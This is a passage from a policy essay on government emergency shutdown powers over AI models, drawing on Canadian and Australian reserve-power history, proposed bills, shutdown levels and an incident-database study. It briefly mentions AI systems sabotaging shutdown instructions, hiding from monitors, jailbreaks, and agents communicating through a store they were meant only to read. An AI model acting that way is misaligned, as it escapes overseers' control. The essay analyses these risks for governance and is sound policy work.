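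The bill therefore does not cover the unreleased model, and an order against the GPT model would rest on a disputed reading of the exclusion. An official who had to act that night would not want to depend on that reading.

The June order fails more clearly, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been on the market for three days and had earned nothing in 2025. If revenue means revenue from the particular system, even the best-selling new model would be exempt until the calendar year after its release. Congress probably would not want that, and the secretary could close the gap when revising the definitions.

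There was no covered incident either. Fable had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses from the jailbreak. A jailbroken model arguably pursues goals its developer did not intend, but the bill excludes structured testing, which Amazon's research appears to be. The act would not have authorised the June order, but it would not have prevented it either, because it leaves the export-control laws unchanged.

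The other instruments give different answers.

| Instrument | The July 2026 incident | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| UK amendment | Probably not, since there was no sign of a catastrophic risk to British networks | No, since the stated concern was a jailbreak and not a compromised network |
| Article 93 | Possibly for the released model, but the act largely exempts testing before release | Possibly, if the Commission thought the jailbreak serious enough |
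| Amodei's proposals | Possibly, through the power over training | Possibly, if outside tests supported the concern |

California's recommendation is too vague to apply to either case. Measures that require something to have gone wrong generally would not have covered either one. Those based on risk might have, but they leave much more to an official's judgement.

### Waiting for harm or acting on risk

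Waiting for serious harm before stopping an AI system has advantages. A court can check whether there were ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a company can understand that threshold in advance, and an official can't easily invent such harm to punish a company the government dislikes. The drawback is that no one may act until the first disaster has happened, and a system capable of one disaster might cause a second before the order arrives.

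Harm is also slow to establish. Adding up the losses from a cyberattack can take weeks, and investigators may disagree about how much the AI system contributed. Under H.R. 9917, a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is almost as long as the entire June order lasted (18 days).

Past harm is also an imperfect guide to future danger. A fault in a widely used system could cost businesses $100 million in an afternoon and be fixed by the evening, so the trigger would be met when there was nothing left to stop. H.R. 9917 handles this reasonably well by tying the response to the "immediacy" of the incident.

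Acting on risk could prevent the first disaster, but it would lead to more mistakes, which would harm people who had done nothing wrong. Companies might also respond to a vague risk-based power by keeping models out of the country. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Those figures concern regulation in general, but an unpredictable shutdown power would be unlikely to reduce them.

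A simple calculation shows why the choice is hard. Suppose that shutting down a model by mistake costs $500 million, and that failing to stop a dangerous one leads to an attack costing $50 billion. If a shutdown would certainly prevent the attack, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of the attack is above 1 per cent:

$500 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.01

Following this rule would be sensible, but if an official issued 100 orders, each at a risk just over 1 per cent, about 99 would turn out to have been unnecessary. The public would see a long series of false alarms, and the companies could credibly complain about each one. A reserve power depends on people believing that its holder uses it only when there is no decent alternative, and a risk-based power can lose that reputation even if the decisions to use it are right on average.

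The numbers in this calculation are also much less certain than they look. If the real chance of an attack were 0.1 per cent, the same order would be a mistake, and officials will rarely be able to tell 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent in an evening. Risk still matters, but this uncertainty makes "a risk of serious harm" too weak a trigger without some requirement about the evidence.

### What the rules on dissolution suggest

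The customs on refusing an election deal with a similar problem by giving more weight to past events than to forecasts. Officials applying a trigger based on harm would be roughly in the position of Guichon, who could rely on a recorded vote, while those applying one based on risk would have to make the kind of forecast that Byng made and that the third Lascelles condition requires.

A law for stopping AI systems cannot simply copy the governor general's practice of waiting, because waiting for evidence about an AI system could lead to deaths. In a dispute over dissolution, a governor general who wants better evidence can usually let the House vote, which takes days and injures nobody. Errors in such a dispute are also bearable. Wrongly refusing an election leads to a weak government and probably an election soon afterwards, as in 1926, while wrongly granting one puts the country through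 an unnecessary campaign.

An emergency override for AI can copy the preference for recorded facts, because some facts about an AI system are worrying before anyone is hurt. H.R. 9917 includes two examples, sabotaging a shutdown instruction and hiding from a monitor. Investigators can document these events and other people can check them, much as anyone can check how members voted. I would keep these triggers, limit the loss-of-control trigger to cases with serious possible consequences, and change the exclusion for testing.

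The exclusion makes sense, but only while the behaviour stays inside the test. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so a thorough test should produce alarming results. If those results could get a product shut down, companies would be tempted to test less or to avoid recording what they found. A better rule would end the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers or people outside the controlled environment. That rule, with a definition of covered systems that included unreleased models, would have brought the July incident within the law without punishing ordinary testing.

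The June order needs a different fix, because it responded to a worrying test result for a product already on sale. A law could allow an order if an independent tester confirmed that the safeguards failed and that the model then gave users a dangerous ability they could not get from other available models. If Anthropic's later comparison was right, Fable probably would not have met the second condition and would have stayed online.

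Independent testing could take days, which may be too long in a real emergency. To act sooner, officials could adapt the graduated measures in H.R. 9917, although the bill uses them only to describe what companies must be able to do. Officials could restrict one ability, such as finding weaknesses in software, on credible but unconfirmed evidence, and would need the confirmed finding before shutting down the whole model. In June, that would have left most of Fable's customers with a working product while somebody checked the Amazon report.

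## Who should hold the power

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence meets a trigger, however carefully lawmakers draft it. H.R. 9917 would leave that decision to the secretary of homeland security, the British amendment to a secretary of state, and the EU's act to the Commission. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

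*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites Rozenshtein's earlier argument in Lawfare that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. A looser standard leaves more to the judgement of whoever holds the power.

### Six tests of independence

An official can be independent in some ways and not in others. The independence of whoever holds the override depends on who appoints them, how long they can count on keeping the job, who can remove them early, where they get information, who employs their staff, and whether they gain or lose by the outcome. The governor general does badly on most of these criteria.

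HillNotes' *The Evolution of the Selection and Appointment of the Governor General* (2026) describes how prime ministers have sometimes tried to make their choice of governor general less personal. In 1935 Prime Minister R. B. Bennett consulted the opposition leader, Mackenzie King, before recommending Lord Tweedsmuir. In 2010 Stephen Harper asked a committee to suggest people who could serve "without partisanship", which led to David Johnston's appointment. But Julie Payette's appointment in 2017 involved no advisory group, and a cabinet minister co-chaired the group that helped choose her successor. Prime Minister Mark Carney did not mention any group when he announced Louise Arbour's appointment in 2026. Arbour is a retired Supreme Court justice, as ABC News' *Retired Supreme Court justice becomes Canada's Governor General* (2026) reports, so prime ministers can choose well without a committee,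 but nothing obliges them to.

The governor general's tenure is no more secure. *An Act respecting the procedure for the appointment and removal* (Bill C-569), a 2014 House of Commons of Canada bill that never became law, states in its preamble that by convention the Crown extends a governor general's term, or ends it by removal, on the prime minister's advice. The bill would have required the prime minister to put a motion to the House before advising removal. A prime minister with a majority would have won the vote, but would first have had to defend the removal in public.

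Lagassé (2021), in *L’Affaire Payette and the Office of the Governor General*, argues that a safeguard already exists because the monarch could reject a request to remove a governor general who was preventing a prime minister from acting unconstitutionally. No Canadian prime minister has tested this, and an Australian case suggests that a governor general would be unwise to rely on it.

The governor general also has hardly any means of getting information. The Office of the Secretary to the Governor General's *About the Office* lists branches for events, residences, honours, human resources, communications, technology and finance, but none for investigations or legal advice. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Rob Walsh, the House of Commons' law clerk, told a committee that he had always expected governors general to get legal advice from the Privy Council Office, which is part of the prime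 minister's own government. He was surprised that Michaëlle Jean had used outside advice, because such advice "could run against the advice of the Prime Minister". That possibility seems a good reason for a governor general to get outside advice when deciding whether to refuse a prime minister.

The office of governor general does best at limiting personal interest. Lagassé explains that a generous pension means governors general don't have to worry about their next job, and he would prefer people near retirement with no party ties. The holder of an AI override would need similar protection, since a technical expert might otherwise hope to work for one of the AI companies later.

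A governor general can manage with little information because anyone can count seats and votes. AI test results are harder to get and interpret, so for someone holding an AI override modelled on the governor general's office, having so little information would be a serious weakness.

### The race to the Palace

The Australian dismissal of 1975 shows how insecure tenure can affect the conduct of someone who holds reserve powers. Opposition leader Malcolm Fraser had enough Senate votes to hold up Prime Minister Gough Whitlam's budget bills, and from 16 October he refused to let them pass unless Whitlam called a lower-house election. Whitlam refused. *The dismissal* (Madden and Laing, 2025) records that Governor-General John Kerr obtained formal advice from the chief justice, Garfield Barwick, on 10 November and dismissed Whitlam the next day. Kerr made Fraser caretaker prime minister and then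 dissolved both houses on Fraser's advice, although the lower house had just voted no confidence in him. Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

Kerr gave Whitlam no warning before dismissing him. He explained why nine days later in a private letter to the Queen's secretary, *Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975*. Whitlam had repeatedly talked of "a race to the Palace", in which he would ask the Queen to dismiss Kerr before Kerr could dismiss him, and Kerr privately took this as a threat. According to The Canberra Times' *Letters describe country on collision course of historic proportions*, Whitlam made the remark as a joke at an official dinner in October, and everyone laughed, including Kerr.

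He had some reason to. According to The Conversation's *‘Palace letters’ show the queen did not advise, or encourage, Kerr*, Whitlam had recently persuaded the Queen to strip the governor of Queensland of his right to stand in for Kerr, merely for accusing the government of "fumbling ineptitude". Kerr had also learned that the Queen would dislike advice to remove him but would follow it in the end. So in 1975, at least, the Palace did not offer the protection Lagassé describes.

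Kerr could dismiss Whitlam on the spot, but Whitlam needed the Queen to remove Kerr. Kerr would have lost that advantage if he had given Whitlam a day to reconsider, so his safest course was to say nothing until he was ready to dismiss him.

### Kerr's defence and the case against him

Kerr publicly defended the dismissal the same day in his *Statement by the Governor-General*. He argued that a prime minister who cannot get Parliament to approve the money for running the government must resign or call an election. If the prime minister will do neither, he argued, the governor-general has a duty to dismiss them, and the voters can then decide.

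In the private letter, Kerr added that a warning could have created "an impossible position for The Queen", with each man trying to dismiss the other. If Whitlam had acted first, an inexperienced replacement for Kerr would have faced the same deadlock. Kerr was also sure that Whitlam would never back down. According to a more recent defence in The Spectator Australia, Whitlam did not need a warning, since he had joked publicly at least three times about being dismissed and didn't think Kerr had the courage to do it.

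In *The Coup Twenty Years After*, Whitlam (1995) replied that the government had enough money until 30 November and that several opposition senators were about to give way. He also cited official records, found by the journalist Paul Kelly, of a 21 October meeting where Kerr told Fraser that he could not let Whitlam know what he had in mind. If the records are right, the opposition leader knew more about the governor-general's fears than the prime minister did. Whitlam asked what people should think of an official who justified deception by "fear of risking his own job".

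The Conversation's *Palace letters reveal the palace's fingerprints on the dismissal* describes Kerr's position as one of "moral hazard", because the course that protected his job was also the reckless one. Whitlam had told him privately that he planned an election for half the Senate and then, if the deadlock continued, one for both houses in February 1976. Whitlam had also said he would replace Kerr if Kerr got in the way. On that timetable, the dismissal ended the crisis at most three months early. The historian Jenny Hocking is more critical in Pearls and Irritations' *A calculated plot, an ambush, a coup*, which quotes Sam Mostyn, the current governor-general, as saying of dismissing a prime minister without warning, "I would not act in that way."

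Kerr's case for an election is much better than his case for secrecy. He admitted in the letter that Whitlam might conceivably have changed his mind if warned. If Whitlam had then called an election, Kerr would have got what he said he wanted without dismissing him. Kerr left the danger to his own position out of his public statement, so Australians could not weigh it when they voted. His fear clearly affected how he acted, though it does not prove that he acted mainly to save himself.

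Secure tenure would not have removed all the pressure on Kerr. Fraser told him that he would publicly blame him for damaging the Crown if Kerr failed to use the power, and Kerr heard "an element of threat" in that too. But if Whitlam had been unable to remove him for a month, Kerr could have warned Whitlam and waited for an answer.

A holder who can be dismissed overnight can keep the job by never using the power or by using it without notice. Both would be bad in an AI override, because a company that gets a day's warning may be able to fix the fault or withdraw the model itself. The law should therefore make removing the holder slower than issuing a stop order, for example by preventing any removal from taking effect while a warning or an order is outstanding.

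The affair also shows why whoever holds the power needs staff. Kerr had asked the government's law officers for an opinion and received only a draft, days before the dismissal. He turned instead to Barwick, whom Whitlam had advised him not to consult. According to Whitlam, Kerr asked Fraser in 1976 for money to hire his own lawyers, and Fraser replied that a governor-general's legal advisers were the government's law officers.

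### Seven possible holders

No candidate for holding an AI override passes every test.

| Holder | Who appoints and removes | Information and staff | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor general, for comparison | The Crown, on the prime minister's advice | Almost none | Little, apart from keeping the job |
| Cabinet minister | The head of government, at any time | A whole department | Party, economy and reputation |
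| Security department | The head of government, through its minister | Strong on threats, weaker on ordinary users | May buy from the company or be in dispute with it |
| Regulator | The government, often for a fixed term | Strong if it can inspect companies | Blame for accidents |
| Court | The government, but removal is very hard | Mostly what the parties provide | Very little |
| AI security institute | Usually a minister | Strongest on the models themselves | Needs companies to cooperate |
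| Officer of Parliament | Parliament has to agree | Would have to be built up | Little |
| Panel | Can be split among several bodies | Depends on its staff | Varies by member |

### Ministers and security departments

A minister can act within the hour, call on every department for information, and answer to elected politicians afterwards. In Canada or Britain, the House of Commons can also bring down the minister's government. But a prime minister can sack a minister at will, so in practice the prime minister would hold the power. Ministers also want investment, good headlines and re-election, and some will have quarrelled publicly with the company concerned.

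A security department knows more about attackers and can read classified evidence. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that H.R. 9917 gives CISA, the cybersecurity agency through which the secretary would act, "far too much discretion" over what counts as a frontier AI risk. The objection is overstated but has some merit, because the bill's loss-of-control category is loose.

A bigger difficulty is that security departments also buy AI. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* notes that officials had previously reserved the relevant procurement law for foreign adversaries such as Huawei.

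In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that this ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

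The second ruling does not cancel the first court's finding of retaliation, because the two rulings concern different laws. But that finding does not show that every use of a security power against Anthropic was political. The designations are indirect evidence about stop orders, since they restricted government business with the company and did not take a model away from the public. They do show a department in a contract dispute deciding whether the other party was a danger to the country, and it was the wrong body to decide that even if its motives were good.

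Another problem is that H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to restrict or stop a model that is already running, while the appeals court majority treated a company's influence over its models as a risk. A company could build the controls that one department demands and find that another counts them against it. Foreign customers may have a similar worry. The CyberScoop article asks which government would want American AI agents that someone in the United States can switch off. A security department should give evidence to whoever holds the override power, but should not hold that power itself.

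### Regulators and courts

A regulator could have technical staff, fixed terms and powers of inspection. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an American agency could require approval of models before release. This is partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. They also warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. Congress could write a faster procedure for emergencies, but an agency could not safely invent its own.

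Fixed terms may protect regulators less than they appear to. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Regulators are also likely to take more blame for a disaster they allowed than for an unnecessary shutdown, which could make them too quick to act, though long contact with the same few companies could make them too slow.

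Judges have the most secure tenure and usually no stake in the outcome. They can also issue urgent orders within hours if someone brings them a case. But they have no technical staff and depend on what the parties tell them, which would be a serious handicap on the first night of an emergency.

Courts should also stay out of the first decision so that they can judge the order later. Barwick's role in the 1975 dismissal shows the danger. He advised Kerr in writing beforehand, and according to Whitlam, he revealed many years later that Kerr had asked him to show the letter to two other judges on his court. Whitlam believed that Kerr wanted their support in case the government challenged the dismissal. Whatever Kerr's motive, the court would have struggled to appear neutral if it had heard such a challenge.

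### Institutes with a crisis mandate

Several governments have AI safety or security institutes, which test models and advise officials. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, proposes that governments give these institutes formal roles in a crisis. The institutes already run joint tests and have agreements with the leading AI companies, so they have access that other public bodies lack.

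The paper bases its argument on earlier emergencies. After the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments could draw on technical bodies that people already trusted. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had a global role but no means of enforcement, and countries largely acted on their own. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments should establish authority before a crisis, because they will not have time during one.

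The paper also proposes emergency powers that start automatically when "pre-defined" conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict how companies operate, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. This is a sensible outline, but the hardest step is deciding whether the conditions have been met. The powers cannot start automatically if people disagree about whether a model has escaped control, and the paper does not settle whether an institute, a minister or somebody else would decide.

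Others want institutes to stay out of enforcement. According to LawAI, a research organisation, the German debate seems to be moving towards a purely scientific and technical institute, and interest groups there want it kept clearly separate from the regulators. The Seoul Statement of Intent, an international agreement on these institutes, also describes their work as research, testing and guidance.

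The German approach has a practical advantage. Institutes depend on companies' goodwill for much of their access, and a company will be more reluctant to share an alarming result with a body that can shut down its product. Existing institutes are not very independent either. Britain's is part of a government department, and the American one is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June order.

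It would be better for an institute to report whether a safeguard had failed and what the model then did, and for a different person or body to decide whether that justified cutting off the model's users. Experts in testing models have no special knowledge of how many hospitals can manage without one. The separation would also stop testers from judging their own results, though it would not make companies completely frank, since a report could still lead to a shutdown.

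### Officers of Parliament and panels

Some officials work for Parliament rather than the government. Canada's auditor general, who examines public spending, is a good model for the holder of an emergency override. Before appointing an auditor general, the government must consult the party leaders and get the approval of both houses. The auditor general serves a single ten-year term, and the government can end it early only for cause and at the request of both houses.

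An officer appointed this way would pass the tests that Kerr failed. But most such officers investigate and report, and seldom give orders that take effect at once, so an override would be an unusual addition to the job. Parliament would have to pay for technical staff who might have little to do in most years. A single officer could also become as isolated as Byng was after his refusal.

A panel would spread the responsibility and could reduce mistakes. Suppose that each of three members has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly favouring an order, and that they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them are wrong is:

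3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Requiring a majority of the three members would cut the rate of wrongful orders from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent if they made errors independently. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the members would read the same reports and talk to each other. If all three believed the same misleading test result, the panel would be no better than one person.

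Panels also take longer to assemble, and their members can avoid personal responsibility for a collective decision. The law could reduce both problems by letting two members act by telephone and requiring each to give signed reasons. Different bodies could choose the members, so a government would need several vacancies to control the result. A panel of three with an institute's technical report probably comes closest to passing all six tests.

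### Company boards

Companies can stop their own models faster than any government can, and know the most about them. Their directors have a financial stake, however. OpenAI tried to avoid this by putting a non-profit board in charge of its business. On 17 November 2023 that board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

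The board had full legal authority but almost no other support. It had given the staff very little explanation for the removal, which made the decision harder to defend. The board depended on the employees, many of whom owned a stake in the company, a financial interest that the board's own members had given up.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. A non-profit foundation controls it, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general insisted on this power while reviewing the change. It is more precise than the power to sack a chief executive, but when the new structure took effect, the foundation and the company had almost the same board members, including Altman. The committee could be a useful first check, but a government should not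 count on it when stopping a model would cost the company billions.

### The mandate objection

One objection to giving the power to an independent panel is that nobody elected it. Even if the likelihood of an attack is a technical question, the amount of risk a country should accept is not. A panel that stopped a model over a 1 per cent risk of disaster would be deciding that avoiding that risk justified certain harm to patients, businesses and shareholders. Voters normally expect to be able to remove people who make such choices.

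Public concern about AI might support passing a law, but a panel cannot use it to decide whether to stop a particular model at a particular time. Frazier cites a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

Suspending an AI service can have lasting effects. The June order came at a critical time for Anthropic's share sale and interrupted the defensive work of organisations that used Mythos 5. The usual reply, that a stop order only suspends a service and elected politicians can decide what happens next, resembles Kerr's defence that he was only letting the voters decide. But Kerr also chose when they would vote and who would be prime minister during the campaign.

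The reply is therefore persuasive only for short orders. An elected politician should have to take responsibility for a longer one, as Meighen did for Byng's refusal. The legislature can supply part of the mandate beforehand by defining in the trigger how serious a danger must be to justify an order. A minister can supply the rest by publicly adopting the order within a few days, and the order lapses if no minister does.

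The objection is also weaker when the alternative is an American cabinet secretary. Nobody elected Lutnick either, and his authority came from a president whom voters chose for many other reasons. A panel with a narrow trigger and a short time limit would arguably have a clearer mandate for a stop order than he had in June, because the legislature would have approved that specific power.

The mandate objection is most serious when the panel refuses to act. If a minister believes an attack is under way and three unelected experts disagree, it is hard to argue that the experts should prevail. The law could let the minister issue the order anyway, but only in the minister's own name and with the panel's objections published beside it. Some ministers would still misuse that route, but they could not claim that the experts had agreed.

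## Keeping an unused power usable

Years may pass between stop orders, whoever holds the override. Before the next one, the officials who issued the last may have left, companies will have rebuilt their systems, and few people may believe that anyone would issue another. In Canada, the power to refuse an election still matters after a century of very little use, but two federal powers over provincial laws have almost no influence left after long disuse.

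### What a power does while nobody uses it

The most familiar effect of an unused power is deterrence. Ministers avoid requests that the Crown might refuse, so the Crown seldom has to refuse one. Deterrence works only if ministers believe the Crown would act and know roughly what would provoke it. After the June 2026 order, AI companies had good reason to believe that the US government would act, but they had no published standard for what to avoid.

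An unused power also affects bargaining. In 2008, Harper promised Jean an early return of Parliament, and he might have asked for a longer break if he had been sure she could not refuse. In Canada's first decades, federal justice ministers bargained more openly, and often got a province to amend a law by threatening to cancel it.

The holder of an AI override could use it to bargain with companies without issuing an order. This would be useful but hard for outsiders to see. If a company changes a model after a phone call, there is no stop order for a court or legislature to examine. An official could mention the power at forty meetings but appear restrained because they issued only one order in ten years. The law should require the holder to record each time it raises the power with a company and publish the number each year.

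The prospect of an order can also make people prepare. A developer that may have to shut down a model within an hour has a reason to build the controls to do it, and a hospital that may lose the model has a reason to keep another way of working. These preparations can help even if no order ever comes. As Perez notes, Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion with its own defences before it knew where the attack came from.

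### Disallowance and reservation

The Constitution Act, 1867 gave the federal government two ways to block provincial laws. Disallowance lets the federal cabinet cancel a provincial law within a year of receiving it. Reservation lets a lieutenant governor send a bill to Ottawa instead of approving or rejecting it, and the bill lapses unless the federal government approves it within a year.

Britain originally held similar powers over Canada's federal laws. The encyclopedia article *Disallowance and reservation in Canada* describes royal instructions to reserve bills on eight subjects, including divorce, new legal tender and conflicts with British treaties. The justice minister, Edward Blake, asked Britain for more independence in 1876, and Britain withdrew that part of the instructions two years later.

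The federal powers over the provinces lasted longer. Historians usually date the last disallowance to 1943, when the cabinet cancelled an Alberta law that restricted land sales to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a communal religious group. The last reservation came in 1961, when Frank Bastedo, the lieutenant governor of Saskatchewan, reserved a bill on mineral contracts without consulting Diefenbaker's government. The move surprised the government, which approved the bill within weeks.

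Canada has not repealed its powers of disallowance and reservation. Its Supreme Court held in 1938 that both remained in force, but noted in 1998 that many scholars considered disallowance abandoned. A companion article, *Disallowance and reservation*, describes the powers as operative but generally dormant. It adds that Australia's federal government never had the power to block state laws, and that Britain's powers of disallowance and reservation over the Australian states fell out of use before they were formally abolished.

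Courts had taken over much of the role of disallowance. They can strike down a provincial law that exceeds the province's authority, and because they hear both sides and publish their reasons, a province can accept their ruling more easily than cancellation by a rival government. According to the same article, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau thought disallowance justified only when a law clearly violated federal power or caused disorder beyond the province. Courts handle the first kind of case well, so Trudeau's view left few uses for disallowance.

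Provinces no longer appear to draft laws with disallowance in mind, so it no longer deters them. But a federal cabinet could still lawfully use it, and Bastedo showed that a neglected power can surprise even the government that is supposed to control it. A forgotten power is arguably worse than none, because it deters nobody but someone can still use it on impulse.

The power to refuse an election has outlasted these powers partly because courts will not choose a prime minister, which leaves the Crown's representative with a job that nobody else can do. Guichon's refusal in 2017 reminded politicians of that job. An AI override would probably last for the same reason, but only while ordinary regulation could not do its work. A legislature could force itself to reconsider the override by making it expire every five years unless members renewed it, but a deadlocked legislature might then let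 a useful power lapse by accident.

A power can also weaken because its holder loses support. Munro (2009), in *The Turmoil Surrounding the Prorogation of Canada’s 40th Parliament & the Crown*, points to a 1935 cabinet order that allowed only the prime minister to give the Crown certain advice. Diefenbaker said it turned the prime minister from first among equals into first without equals. The order did not change the governor general's legal powers, but a governor general who doubted a prime minister's advice could no longer expect a competing recommendation from the cabinet.

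### MacKinnon's fire extinguisher

In *The Crown in Canada* (1976), the political scientist Frank MacKinnon called governors general and lieutenant governors "constitutional fire extinguishers". People consider a fire extinguisher useful even if there has never been a fire. They put it where everyone can see it, hope never to need it and punish anyone who tampers with it.

MacKinnon's comparison of the reserve powers to a fire extinguisher explains well why disuse need not count against a power, but it leaves out maintenance. An inspector can check an extinguisher's pressure and, every few years, empty and refill it. A governor general can study precedents and find a good lawyer, but can learn only by refusing a prime minister whether he or she would accept the refusal and whether another leader could govern, as Byng did within a week of refusing King.

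A reserve power also changes when it is used, unlike a fire extinguisher, which works as before once refilled. Each refusal of a prime minister's advice becomes a precedent, and people still disagree about what the 1926 precedent means.

Even working equipment depends on someone deciding to use it. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, which required no permission or expertise to use. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

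An AI override would rely on software, contracts and telephone numbers, so inspectors could check much more of it than of a constitutional convention, though they could not test the override holder's willingness to act in the same way.

### What each stop leaves running

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone could stop an AI system. Each level has an owner with technical control, who may not be the developer. Each also allows narrow and broad actions, such as blocking one network address or many, or disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre.

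Perez lists six sites for stopping an AI agent and what may survive a stop at each. The table below draws on both accounts.

| Where the stop takes effect | Who usually controls it | What it does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer, or a business reselling access | Blocks chosen accounts or addresses | The model, for everyone else |
| The developer's model | The developer | Ends new output from its servers | Agents' programs, and instructions already sent |
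| An agent's tools | The business using the agent | Cuts off email, payments or another tool | The program, which may find another tool |
| The cloud server running the agent | That business or its cloud provider | Ends that copy of the program | The model, and any copy started elsewhere |
| The data centre | Its operator or the power company | Ends everything in the building | Systems in other buildings |
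| The chips | In principle, the chip maker or a regulator | Prevents the chips from working | Chips without such a control |

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to buy stock. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the program directing the agent runs on a server the retailer rents from a cloud provider. If the developer stops the model at noon, suppliers still deliver what the agent ordered at 11:59. The program also keeps running, and it may switch to another company's model if the retailer has set it up that way.

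If the cloud provider shuts down the rented server instead, the model still serves every other customer and the retailer can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power to one data centre would stop both the model and the program only if both ran there. The power cut could also destroy the logs that investigators need.

None of these stops can undo an email already sent or a payment already made. Perez therefore suggests delaying when some of an agent's actions become final, e.g. by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay would also slow down legitimate users, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

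Before choosing where to act, an official would have to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would be least disruptive, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. Feldgoise and colleagues add that someone must then check that the intervention worked. In their examples, a company might block a criminal who is using a commercial model by restricting access, while an escaped agent that its operator does not know about might require broader action by several companies.

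An official without this information will probably stop too much. A missing control can have the same effect. In June, Anthropic had to cut off Americans because it could not separate them from foreign users.

The information also goes out of date. A company may change cloud providers, combine several models in one product or lose the engineer who built its shutdown control. Changes like these could stop the override from working even if the law stays the same.

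New ways of using AI also create new places to intervene. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez counts this channel as a place to intervene, in addition to the original six. A June inventory of shutdown controls would probably have missed it.

### What has stopped AI systems so far

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. It held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, and Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the other 1,400 independently. They recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and whether stopping it had been feasible.

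Perez resolved their disagreements partly by personal judgement and partly by rules set in advance. The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of those incidents, about 80 per cent. Of the 241 stops, companies and other private organisations accounted for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. The remaining 32 were automatic technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a literal kill switch.

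The 80 per cent figure does not show that 80 per cent of dangerous systems stay in use. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm. When a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the collision was already over. The database also collects things that went wrong, so a system that somebody stopped in time is less likely to appear in it.

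We learn more about dormant powers from why the systems were not stopped. Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 cases, about a third, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means or the authority ready. The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of these cases and technical in 126.

For AI agents, by contrast, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases, mostly involving vehicles and robots. A law granting authority over such systems would achieve little unless somebody also built the means to stop them.

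The coding of these reasons was less reliable than the count of stops. The two models agreed on feasibility in about 60 per cent of incidents and on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 cases they had agreed on, mostly difficult ones, and corrected five. The coding rules automatically treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. The finding about agents does not depend on that rule, but it is based on a small sample of 35 incidents.

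Perez also surveyed forty instruments for governing AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. That proportion slightly understates how common such requirements are in law, because twelve of the forty are international texts, technical standards or corporate commitments, and thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots. Seven of the remaining fifteen contain a binding requirement.

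The content of the seven laws is the bigger weakness. Only the EU's AI Act and one law each from South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others mainly apply to a service or its use. None of the seven covers the servers, chips or power supply that a model needs, or explains how to coordinate a stop across several companies.

South Korea shows that a power can be unusable from the start. A 2020 provision lets the head of any central government agency ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse, but Perez points out that no dedicated institution supports the power. A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to implement such a shutdown. Korea apparently lacked the machinery to use its power, which is a different problem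 from that of Canada's disallowance power, which could be used but lost its purpose.

### Capability duties

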